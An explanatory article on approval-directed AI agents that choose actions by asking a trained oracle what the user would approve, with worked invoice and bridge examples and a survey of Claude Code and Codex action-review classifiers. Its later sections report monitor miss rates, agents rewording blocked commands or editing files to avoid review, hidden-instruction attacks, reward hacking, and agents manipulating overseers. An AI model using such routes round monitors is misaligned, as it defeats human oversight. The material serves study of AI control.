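# Using a trained question-answering system to choose an AI agent's actions

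## What it means for an agent to ask what it should do

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as sending messages, editing files, placing orders or paying bills. In many designs, the agent has a goal and takes whatever action it expects to serve that goal best. In a different design, the agent has no goal of its own. Before each action, it asks a trained question-answering system, roughly, "what should I do now?" and carries out the answer. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that behave as their users intend), worked out the main versions of this scheme between 2012 and 2016.

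### The parts and the loop

The oracle is the trained system that answers questions and does nothing else. The agent is the program around it, which writes the question and carries out the chosen action. The user is the person or group whose wishes the agent should serve. The overseer is the person or process whose answers or ratings train the oracle. User and overseer are often the same person, but a user can leave the overseeing to others she trusts, such as the engineers who built the agent. Approval is the rating an overseer gives a proposed action, or would give if she saw it.

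To make a decision, the agent describes its situation, including what it has observed and what it has stored in memory from earlier steps, and sends the description to the oracle with a question about what to do. It acts on the oracle's answer, updates the description with its new observations, and asks again. In Christiano's post *Safe AI from question-answering*, the question is which decision the user would think best after considering the agent's situation at great length, and the agent takes the action to which the oracle gives the highest probability. Every decision in that post is a choice between two options, which loses little generality because a long enough series of yes-or-no choices can spell out any message. The agent also uses questions of the same kind to decide what to write into its memory after a new observation.

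An agent cannot ask the oracle about every operation it performs. Asking a question takes many small operations, and if each of them needed a question first, the agent would never do anything. Christiano's *Approval directed agents* avoids this by leaving the low-level steps to ordinary program code and simple heuristics. Whoever builds the agent therefore has to decide which steps count as decisions. Sending money surely counts, but opening an email attachment might not.

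### An unusual invoice

For example, an office assistant agent might handle the post and payments of a small firm for its user, the firm's owner. An invoice arrives from a long-time supplier. The work it lists is plausible, but the sum is well above the usual, and the bank account is different from the one on earlier invoices. The supplier may have done a bigger job and changed banks, or a thief may have got into the supplier's mailbox. The agent can pay the invoice, hold it, or ask the owner. A payment is hard to get back, holding the invoice may annoy an honest supplier, and asking takes up the owner's time, which she bought the assistant to save.

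The agent writes its description, which includes the text of the invoice, the earlier invoices, the two discrepancies, and whatever the owner has said about payments in the past. It then asks the oracle how good the owner would think each of the three actions if she understood the situation and took some time over it. The oracle gives paying a low rating, holding a fairly high one, and asking the highest, so the agent sends the owner a short message. She rings the supplier and writes back that the new account is genuine. The agent adds her reply to the description and asks the same questions again, and this time paying gets the highest rating.

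This works without a rule about changed bank details or a goal of preventing fraud. It depends entirely on the oracle's predictions about the owner. Asking her is also an action on the list, with a rating like the others. Christiano relies on this for cases that the oracle understands badly. So long as the overseer approves of being consulted when the agent is in doubt, an agent with a poor grasp of her wishes can still choose a highly rated action by asking her.

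### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Suppose the owner had instead given the assistant the fixed goal of keeping the firm's costs down. The assistant could do this by never paying anyone, until the suppliers stopped delivering. She could fix the goal by adding terms for the firm's reputation, its legal duties and so on, but she would have to think of them all and weight them correctly.

Christiano generalizes the comparison in *Abstract approval-direction*. A goal-directed agent maximizes a utility function U, which assigns a number to each way the future might go. An approval-directed agent picks the action *a* that maximizes V(*a*), which measures how good an action its human operator would consider *a* after reflection. To write down a good U by reflecting, the operator would have to evaluate entire futures, which may span billions of years and contain societies very strange to us.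 To rate one action, she needs only the information that the AI system has. Christiano gives the example of a choice between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The operator only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the agent's evidence and the time it has to think. Similarly, the owner can judge that paying the invoice at once would be rash without knowing whether it is a fraud.

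Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, he argues, the agent will behave carelessly and people will notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because correcting it would interfere with the goal. An agent with a goal may also have a reason to keep running whenever that would let it achieve more, whereas an approval-directed agent shuts down if the user would rate that highest. These arguments assume an idealized agent that predicts well, and Christiano offers no experiments to support them.

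An agent that always takes the top-rated action does have a goal in a sense, namely a high rating. But the rating applies only to the action under consideration, and consequences count only as far as the overseer would take them into account, so the agent has no score it could raise by steering the distant future. Goals are harder to rule out inside the oracle. A system that predicts ratings very well might do so by pursuing goals internally, for example by choosing which calculations to run according to whether they improve its predictions. Christiano proposes making these internal decisions approval-directed too, so that the system runs a calculation because the overseer would rate running it highly. He thought the most important question left for later work was probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way without goals reappearing.

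The other contrast is with reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and receives rewards, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned them. When the reward measures outcomes, nobody needs to understand the actions. This is much of the method's appeal, but it also allows behaviour that nobody wanted. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) cites agents that collected their reward by exploiting a bug in their training simulator. An office assistant rewarded for every invoice it cleared without a complaint would learn to pay promptly, because honest suppliers complain about late payment at once, while an owner cheated by a false invoice may take months to find out.

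What earns the reward matters here, not whether the system uses reinforcement learning. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano uses reinforcement learning to train the part that proposes actions, but the reward is an operator's score for the single proposed action. He acknowledges that it is much easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to build a system that can explain to an operator why a particular motor movement was right.

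When the overseer judges also matters. An agent that maximizes the evaluation a person will give afterwards has a reason to deceive her or manipulate her into changing her mind. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, takes up a comparison that Abram Demski made in 2018. If the agent instead evaluates each plan by the person's present judgment, a plan to brainwash her generally scores badly because she objects to it now, whatever she would say once it had succeeded. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth rescuing, but he rejects the methods by which Christiano hoped to build such agents and says he has no working plan to replace them.

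Judging actions by an overseer's approval limits an agent's ability. A goal-directed chess program plays good moves, while an approval-directed one plays moves its overseer would think are good, so it is limited by the weaker of the two, agent or overseer. To the objection that the overseer might as well play the game herself, Christiano replies that her ratings are mostly hypothetical. The oracle predicts what she would say if she spent hours on a decision that the agent makes in a moment, perhaps with assistants and powerful computers, and it can do so for many agents at once while she does something else. She might also rate small steps, such as which line of play to examine next. An agent that makes billions of such steps, each guided by a prediction of her careful judgment, could play far better than she does.

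### Approve, instruct, prefer

The question "What should I do?" does not specify what the oracle should predict about the user. Christiano, who collected his essays on the subject in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, distinguished three designs and called them all act-based. An approval-directed agent takes the action the user would approve of most. An imitation learner does what the user would tell it to do. A narrow value learner does what the user would prefer it to do. "Narrow" means that it uses her preferences about the task at hand rather than her views on how the world should turn out. The question in *Safe AI from question-answering* fits the approval-directed design, because it is about the decision the user would think best.

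All three would usually handle the post in the same way, but they would act differently when the user's instructions, ratings and interests conflict. Suppose a thief has changed the bank details on an invoice, and the user is always busy and says "just pay it" whenever anybody mentions an invoice. An oracle that predicts her instruction will predict "just pay it", and the agent will pay the thief. An oracle that predicts how she would rate the payment if she saw the changed bank details will predict a low rating.

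Or suppose the assistant could look up the supplier's telephone number in an old contract and put it in the message to the owner, so that she doesn't ring the number on a forged invoice. She would never have thought to order this, so the imitation learner is unlikely to do it, but she would rate it highly once she saw it. The narrow value learner can act without an order or a rating, because it infers from how she has handled money before that she wants her suppliers paid on time and does not want to be robbed. Its actions therefore depend less on whether she makes mistakes in her orders or ratings than on how well it infers what she wants.

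None of the three looks much further ahead than the user does. Christiano regards this as both the source of their safety and their main drawback. A predictor needs only a very vague model of human beings to predict that the user would not approve of her own death, would not order it and does not prefer it. If the model is roughly right but wrong in some details, the predictor will still rate asking the user above manipulating her, which leaves room to correct the details later. Critics grant this for the kinds of actions people usually take. They are less sure of it for an agent that searches widely for the highest-scoring action, because such a search can turn up strange actions that the predictor misjudges.

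### From confined oracles to language models

The idea grew out of proposals to make a powerful AI safe by letting it do nothing except answer questions. According to *Oracle AI*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways of controlling such a system and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. In April 2012, Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* defined a goal for an AI through what a person would conclude after long reflection. He considered it inadequate as a solution, but it was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. *Approval directed agents*, from December 2014, applied the person's judgment to actions instead of outcomes. *Safe AI from question-answering*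 then restated the scheme as a program wrapped around a question-answering box, and warned at the top that it added little beyond a clearer framing. The restatement gives up a safeguard that the early proposals relied on, keeping the oracle away from the world, because an agent carries out the oracle's answers.

When Christiano wrote, nobody had an oracle that could take such a question in plain words. He treated a system that could assign a probability to any English sentence as the easy case, and spent more effort on a system that handles only exact mathematical statements, which requires formal definitions of "the user" and "considered at length". Large language models have made the easy case available. They take a description and a question in ordinary language and answer in the same language, and developers already connect them to tools so that they can act for users. Developers can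 also easily add a check in words before the model acts. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), the model first states what the proposed action would accomplish for the user's task, then looks for evidence against that claim, because a wrong action can pass every check for signs that it is right. The forged invoice would pass such checks because both the supplier and the kind of work are real.

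*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten recent models on a very similar question. Each of its 156 scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model chooses whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Some scenarios concern purchases, much like the invoice example. Three computer-science students labelled the same scenarios. The models agreed with the students' majority label in 50.6% to 73.4% of cases. When Pochampally held one student out of the vote, that student agreed with the other two in 73.8% to 79.8% of cases. The best model therefore came close to the students, who often disagreed with each other.

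That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A three-line keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, reached 69.1% and beat eight of the ten models. Yet its decision changed in only 9 of 48 matched pairs that differed in one relevant feature, such as whether the user could undo the action. The models' decisions also depended on wording. Across five equivalent versions of the question, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points for the steadiest model and by 52.5 for the least steady. The models seem to have trouble with judgment rather than obedience, because the three that Pochampally tested with explicit written rules followed them almost perfectly. A written rule from the owner, such as "never pay into a new account without asking me", makes the oracle's question much easier to answer.

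Pochampally also found that every model stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out tasks with simulated tools than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. This is a reason to make the question of what to do a separate step whose answer binds the agent, rather than trust a model to stop itself partway through a task. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because in the tool version the models had to come up with the action themselves.

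Language models are weaker on the part of the question that names a particular person. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models given rich data about an individual predicted that person's answers with an accuracy score of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. The rich data gave only a modest gain over a prompt with no personal information, and no significant gain over demographic facts alone. In many of the set-ups in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), the models' answers to personality questionnaires stayed close to what people in general would say, with a few exceptions for particular models and traits. An assistant that runs on such an oracle may have a fair idea of what a sensible owner would do about the invoice, but a much poorer idea of what its own owner would do.

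## Turning answers into actions

An oracle outputs a number or a word, and the agent needs a rule for turning that output into an action. Even with the same oracle and overseer, a car can cross a bridge that might be unsafe under one rule and take a longer route under another.

### Rate, spell out, veto

The most direct rule is to rate every candidate action and choose the one with the highest rating. In *Approval directed agents*, the agent asks the oracle how the overseer would rate each possible action from 0 to 1 if she understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The oracle can rarely predict her rating with certainty, so it assigns a probability to each possible rating. The agent averages the ratings, weighted by their probabilities, and carries out the action with the highest average. The office assistant used this rule to choose among its three options for the odd invoice.

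Rating every possible action works only when the list of actions is short, and no program could rate every email it might send to a supplier. *Safe AI from question-answering* proposes choosing the action through a series of yes-or-no questions instead. Twenty questions can pick out one message from about a million, and each further question doubles the number of possible messages. However, each choice is harder to judge than a complete action because, as Christiano notes, its value depends on how the agent will behave afterwards. For example, someone judging whether "Dear Mr Hall" is a good start to an email has to guess how the agent will finish it.

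Under a veto, a different system proposes an action and the oracle only allows or blocks it. Developers can train the proposing system however they like, for instance by rewarding it for finishing tasks, and the oracle answers one question per proposal. A veto also exploits the oracle's mistakes less than a search for the top-rated action does. But the oracle can't add actions, so if the proposing system never suggests ringing the supplier, the agent won't do it. The user's wishes are also considered only after an action is proposed, as a check on a system that may have learned to finish the task with almost no regard for anything else.

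### What the agent puts in the question

An agent that runs for days cannot put everything that has happened into each question, so it includes only its stored state, the summary in its memory. Several different situations could have left the agent with the same stored state, so the judgment has to cover all of them, weighted by how likely each is. Christiano mentions this complication but sets it aside.

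Suppose the assistant's memory holds only the note "owner confirmed new account". The owner may have sent the confirmation herself, or a thief may have sent it in her name. If she would rate the payment 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and 90% of such notes are genuine, paying has an expected rating of 0.9. Asking her again is better if she would rate that above 0.9. If the assistant had also stored how the confirmation arrived, the question-answering system could have given a more precise answer. The assistant decides what to store by asking similar questions, so a poor answer about what to store can lead to a bad payment decision later.

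### Crossing the bridge

Christiano illustrates how ratings can go wrong with an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that the overseer knows for certain whether it will. Suppose she always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing is the best action if the bridge holds, so its expected rating is 0.99, and a detour's is 0.01. The agent therefore drives across, although the overseer would never have wanted it to take a 1% risk of disaster.

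The result changes if her ratings depend on the outcomes. Say she gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.999 to a detour that adds a few minutes, and 0 to a collapse.

| How the overseer rates | Action | If the bridge holds (99%) | If it collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action 1, other 0 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action 1, other 0 | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By outcome | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
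| By outcome | Detour | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Now the agent takes the detour, but only by a margin of 0.009. If the overseer found detours irritating and rated them 0.98, the agent would choose the bridge again. Because a fatal crash is at the bottom of the scale, the ratings of decent actions have to fit into a narrow range near the top. An oracle whose predictions are off by 0.01 could therefore rank those actions in the wrong order.

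Christiano's other remedy is for the overseer to rate actions by what was best given what the agent could know. She rates crossing the bridge highly only if the agent knows that it is safe. Otherwise, the detour gets 1 and the crossing 0, whether or not the bridge would have held, so her ratings don't have to be precise enough to compare a few minutes' delay with a death. But she has to understand which possibilities the agent was considering. Christiano thinks she should probably use both methods. For the office assistant, this would mean a low rating for paying a suspicious invoice, even when the owner knows that it is genuine, and a very low one for paying a thief.

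Yes-or-no questions need a similar correction. If the user names the better action, the oracle gives "cross" a probability of 99%. In *Safe AI from question-answering*, Christiano therefore assumes that the user, after deliberating, picks an answer partly at random, so that the difference between the probabilities of the two answers equals the difference in value between the two actions. With the numbers above, the user would answer "cross" with probability 0.5005 if the bridge is sound and 0.0005 if it isn't. The oracle then gives "cross" a probability of 0.4955, which is just under half, so the agent takes the detour. No real person answers questions this way, but the assumption keeps the analysis simple and lets Christiano prove that better answers lead to better actions.

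The finer scale is needed only because the oracle is uncertain. If it could predict the overseer perfectly, the best action would always get a 1 and the agent would do exactly what she would have told it to do. Christiano adds that when the stakes are high, the overseer should sometimes make the agent consult her even if it has predicted her wishes correctly. Otherwise the agent will also fail to consult her when it is confident but wrong.

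### The limit on ability

Even when the overseer rates actions carefully, the quality of the agent's actions is limited by whichever of the two is less capable. The agent won't play a brilliant chess sacrifice if the overseer wouldn't rate it highly, or if the agent fails to predict that she would. If the agent turns out to be much cleverer than its overseer expected, it can't use the extra ability to devise excellent plans. Christiano calls this a serious problem, though one that people can fix by trial and error.

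Christiano's main replies are that the overseer's long deliberation is only hypothetical and that she can rate very small steps. An agent assembled from many small approved parts may then make decisions too subtle for her to follow, which he counts as an advantage. He also expects overseers to improve along with their agents. An early agent could help its overseer define a better overseer, advise her while she rates, or oversee a stronger successor. All of this depends on the oracle predicting judgments that nobody has made, or on steps that each look good adding up to a good whole. One of the three biggest concerns he listed was whether such an agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer, though he was "cautiously optimistic".

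In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern describes what happened in "advanced chess", where humans teamed up with chess programs and made the final decision even after the programs became stronger players. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among the program's suggestions, which still won games. From about 2007, victories came increasingly from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. These players decided in real time, whereas Christiano's oracle predicts the judgment of an overseer who would have hours, assistants and computers. The comparison therefore counts most heavily against designs in which a real person approves each action.

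The essayist who writes as Gwern uses the chess story in a broader argument that AI systems limited to answering questions will lose to systems that act. The argument is partly about economic competition, where a trading firm that has people check its decisions will lose to one that doesn't. If a human check takes half the time of each decision, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the speed. This barely applies to an agent that acts on the oracle's predictions, because it needs no human for most decisions, but it does apply when the agent takes its usual safe option of asking the user.

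The other part of the argument is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run will learn to answer better than one that can't. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best answerer, since an agent can always decline to act and only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps, and it doesn't show how large the advantage is. Gwern also concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Language models got much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, which suggests that a good answerer needs less freedom to act than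 the argument implies.

If better answers do require such choices, though, the oracle does more than answer questions. Christiano proposes making these internal choices subject to the overseer's approval as well. This requires examples of approval, and he admits that there is far more data about what leads to what than about what users approve of. In practice, developers have mostly built capable agents first and added the judging system afterwards.

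### A kitchen robot and a game player

An early working example of rating every candidate came from Google's robotics researchers. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a wheeled robot with one arm a menu of short skills, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table". Their system, SayCan, computes two numbers for each skill on the menu. A language model estimates the probability that the skill is the right next step for the user's instruction, and a separately trained function estimates the probability that the robot would succeed at it from where it is now. The system multiplies the two:

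score(skill) = P(right next step | instruction, steps so far) × P(success | current state)

The robot carries out the highest-scoring skill, adds its description to the text given to the language model, and scores the whole menu again until "done" scores highest. Using a fixed menu prevents the language model from choosing actions outside the robot's set of skills. If it could answer freely, it might respond to a request for help with a spilled drink by suggesting a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have.

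On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and carried it out successfully 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimates, correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The drop was largest on eleven instructions that tested whether the system accounted for the robot's current situation, where correct plans fell from seven to two. The success estimates were also the system's only source of information about the world. After a skill failed, the text still listed it among the steps taken, and the next decision could lack the information needed to recover. On long tasks, most failures came from choosing "done" too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects.

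SayCan uses the same selection rule as Christiano's agent, but its language model estimates how plausible each step is as the next one in a helpful answer, rather than predicting anyone's approval. This is closer to imitation.

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) adds a moral judgment to the agent's choice of actions. It uses 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which the player types actions and earns points for solving puzzles. A team spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling the morally significant events, from theft to acts of kindness. In expert playthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by these labels, so an agent that learns from points alone is rewarded for some immoral actions.

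In the game-playing agent built by Hendrycks and colleagues, a language model proposes actions and a learned function estimates how many points each will lead to. A classifier trained on a separate collection of everyday moral judgments then lowers the estimate for actions it classes as immoral. The researchers used the games' own moral labels only to evaluate the agent, so it could not simply learn them. With the penalty, the agent behaved immorally much less often than without it and made about as much progress in the games. A large enough expected reward can still outweigh such a penalty, which makes it softer than a veto. The classifier also applied general moral standards and had no information about any particular user. The researchers strongly discouraged using their labelling scheme in deployed systems.

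### Coding agents with a built-in reviewer

Coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a user's computer, now use the veto routinely. They used to ask the user before each risky step. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI company Anthropic reports that users of its agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests, and argues that people stop paying attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a language model classifier approves or blocks each risky step instead. Anthropic released a preview in March 2026 and the general version in July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan.

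The agent can read files and edit them inside the project folder without approval. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier, which works in two passes. The first is a fast filter that makes a yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. Anything it flags goes to a slower pass that reasons about the case. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a set of real cases where the agent had overreached. Adding the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions let through to 17%.

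The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command, and removes the contents of files and web pages because attackers can hide instructions there. When the developers left this material in, the classifier did worse on the overreaching cases. When they removed the user's messages as well, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The trimmed question has a drawback similar to that of the assistant's bare memory note. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

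In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a command as destructive but mistook a vague request, such as "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), for permission to run it. The difficulty was again in working out what the particular user wanted.

A blocked agent gets the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of slipping through, an agent that kept rewording a dangerous command would get it past the classifier before the third block about 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and agents often find a safer route, but a persistent agent could still get a dangerous action through more often than the miss rate for single actions.

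OpenAI built a similar check for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works inside a sandbox, a confined part of the computer, and asks permission to act outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a separate agent reviews these requests instead of the user, and the sandbox's limits stay the same. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

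Both companies measured misses partly on generated attacks and on cases of overreach. Anthropic later added a comparison with people in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 server-maintenance tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not.

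| Test | Actions tested | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' ordinary use | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, real cases of overreach | 52 | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, generated data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands also shown to people | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues, generated overreach | not given | 9.7% | – |
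| Trębacz and colleagues, generated attacks through hidden instructions | not given | 0.7% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier judged | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous tasks, all actions | 253 | 81.0% | – |

The figures vary largely because of the choice of cases. Clear-cut attacks are easy to recognize, while Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard tasks, so they don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's. The 17% figure is the closest to ordinary trouble, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

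In Anthropic's comparison, people were far worse than the classifier at catching dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful, and Anthropic has an interest in the result, but the gap is still very large. The testers' low refusal rate is also a reason not to train an oracle to predict what users click, since an oracle that did so perfectly would approve nearly everything.

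Anthropic's other evidence is harder to interpret. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, possibly based on the work they are doing, which could explain the difference. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks through hidden instructions succeeded against its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the same models with no permission checks, so the classifier can explain little of that result. A collaboration with Apollo Research, a safety organization, provides better evidence about the classifier. After Apollo shared successful attacks and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

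None of these improvements helps when an action never reaches the reviewer. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed anything were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. When the usual cleanup command was unavailable, the agent often edited the underlying files to the same effect, and on those tasks 92.9% of dangerous actions went through. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in Codex, where a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox because the reviewer doesn't check actions there.

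## Which user the question is about, and at what moment

The question "What should I do?" doesn't specify which user's opinion the oracle should predict, when she gives it, what she knows at the time or how long she has to think. Somebody has to settle these details before the oracle can assign a probability to any answer, and different choices can lead the same agent to different actions.

### The clauses of the question

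*Approval directed agents* mostly specifies the user and the moment. Its question is how the overseer would rate an action if she understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide.

Naming the overseer stops the oracle from predicting what people in general would say. Without the clause about understanding, the oracle should predict the opinion the owner holds now, when she hasn't opened the invoice. But "the current situation" could mean only what the agent has observed, or it could include facts the agent lacks, such as whether the invoice is a forgery. If it includes those facts, the imagined owner is like the overseer who knew whether the bridge would hold, and her ratings can make a reckless payment seem worth making. It would be safer to write that she understands everything the agent has observed and nothing else.

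The owner has a few hours to think, which is long enough that she doesn't have to guess, as she would with one minute, but much shorter than a century, after which she might reach conclusions that nobody expects. Christiano chose hours because a short period is easier to predict and leaves her less time to drift from her ordinary values and beliefs. He suggests an even more conservative version, "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions".

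The rating is usually hypothetical, but *Human in counterfactual loop* describes an agent that sometimes asks for a real one. Before each action, it consults a human with a very small probability, and otherwise does what it predicts she would have told it to do. The consultations provide a few real answers to compare with the predictions.

### Three ways to pick out the user

A designer can most easily tell the oracle who the user is by describing her in words, for instance as "the owner of the firm". A designer who wants a better judge can write "the owner, with her accountant beside her", and the oracle will predict what the owner would answer in that situation. This works only if the oracle shares the designer's concepts. Christiano expected real systems to share some human concepts but not others. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, he advised researchers not to count on a system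 developing the right concept on its own for anything as messy as "good" or "what the user wants".

Misinterpretation of ordinary words is less of a worry with language models, although these models still predict a typical owner better than a particular one. Some descriptions refer to the wrong person even when the oracle interprets them correctly. For example, if the legal owner lives abroad and her daughter runs the firm, "the owner" is the wrong person for most questions about invoices.

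Labelled examples let the designer pose the question without sharing a vocabulary with the oracle. The designer gives the oracle past cases, each with a situation, an action and the owner's rating, and the oracle learns to predict ratings for new cases. In Christiano's version, the agent models its observations and a quantity approval_T(*a*), the rating of action *a* at step T. The owner can enter a rating for any action at any step, including steps long past.

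This method doesn't define approval. A capable enough oracle will learn that approval_T(*a*) is whatever number is later entered in the rating field, whether or not the owner enters it. If her secretary fills in the ratings on Friday afternoons, the oracle will learn to predict the ratings the secretary gives then.

The oracle also learns the labeller's mistakes. Christiano's example is a system that learns from human labels which scenes contain people. He expects its output to converge on the labels rather than the truth as the system improves. Similarly, an oracle trained on ratings the owner gave in ten seconds will become very good at predicting ten-second ratings. To predict what she would say after a few hours, it needs examples that took her a few hours, or other information connecting her quick ratings to her slower ones. Christiano thinks designers could add facts about approval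 to the examples, gradually moving towards an explicit definition. He called learning from examples promising but wouldn't want to use it when the stakes are high.

If the oracle handles only exact mathematical statements, the user can be defined formally. *Safe AI from question-answering* defines her as a mapping from what she sees and hears to what she says or types. The designer records many of these input-output pairs and specifies a method for learning a model from them. Running the method would take far too much computation, so it serves only as a definition, and the oracle estimates what the resulting model would answer. The recorded pairs don't have to be ratings, because the aim is to model the person and then ask that model the question about the invoice.

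One such method favours short programs. Take every program *p* that reproduces all the recorded pairs, and give it the weight 2^(−|*p*|), where |*p*| is its length in bits. The probability that the model gives answer *y* to a new question *x* is then:

P(*y* | *x*) = (total weight of the fitting programs that output *y* on *x*) / (total weight of all the fitting programs)

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program 20 bits shorter than another counts about a million times as much. The designer hopes the shortest fitting programs describe the owner's mind.

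*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) gives several reasons why they might not. If the universe follows short deterministic laws, the best program may describe the whole universe and point to the place where the owner's answers appear. This program would fit the record perfectly but contain no separate model of her. It is also unclear what it would output for questions she never received, which include nearly all of the agent's questions.

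Another hazard is that an agent with far greater resources could be simulating her. It could work out what she will say and, if it can alter her surroundings, control her answers without her noticing. She might also realize that others are trying to model her, and change her own behaviour to influence the result. Christiano thought a different measure of simplicity might solve one or another of these problems, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

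Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops the worry about simulators. The Solomonoff prior is the weighting by program length described above. A lawful universe may take very few bits to specify. Conway's Game of Life, for example, has a few simple rules for cells on a grid but produces very rich behaviour. Some short programs therefore probably contain universes with agents. If these agents have preferences about what we do, they have a reason to alter the outputs we would use as predictions.

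*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions a step in this argument. No program can compute the prior exactly, so agents inside a program can't strictly use it or simulate anyone who does. It is then unclear what it would mean for them to look for universes where somebody uses it. The argument might still work with approximations of the prior, but it is about a mathematical definition, not how developers train language models.

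Ordinary systems also have the simpler problem that a model can fit the record without representing the person separately from everything else that shaped it. For example, the owner's emails are partly the work of her secretary, her spelling checker and anyone else who has her password.

### Four moments

The owner's opinion of a payment can change between morning and evening, and again when she learns where the money went. The table lists four forms of the question about the invoice, with made-up ratings for paying at once and for asking her. The example assumes an 80% chance that the invoice is genuine.

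| Whose rating | Question to the oracle | Pay | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner now | If someone rang the owner this minute, how would she rate this action? | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The owner after the action | How will she rate it this evening, when she looks through the day's business? | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The owner in hindsight | How will she rate it in six months, when she knows whether the invoice was genuine? | 0.8 | 0.6 |
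| A hypothetical owner | How would she rate it if she had the whole file and a few hours, and the agent never acted on her answer? | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On the telephone now, the owner recognizes the supplier's name and is annoyed at the interruption. That evening, her rating depends on what the action has shown her. A payment looks like one more line in a list, while a message from the assistant would have drawn her attention to the new account. In hindsight, she rates paying 1 if the invoice was genuine and 0 if it was forged, for an expected rating of 0.8. She rates asking 1 if it stopped a theft and 0.5 if it was unnecessary, for an expected rating of 0.6. The hypothetical owner has time to compare the bank details and considers an immediate payment rash. The agent therefore pays if the question is about the owner now or in hindsight, and asks her if it is about the owner that evening or the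 hypothetical owner.

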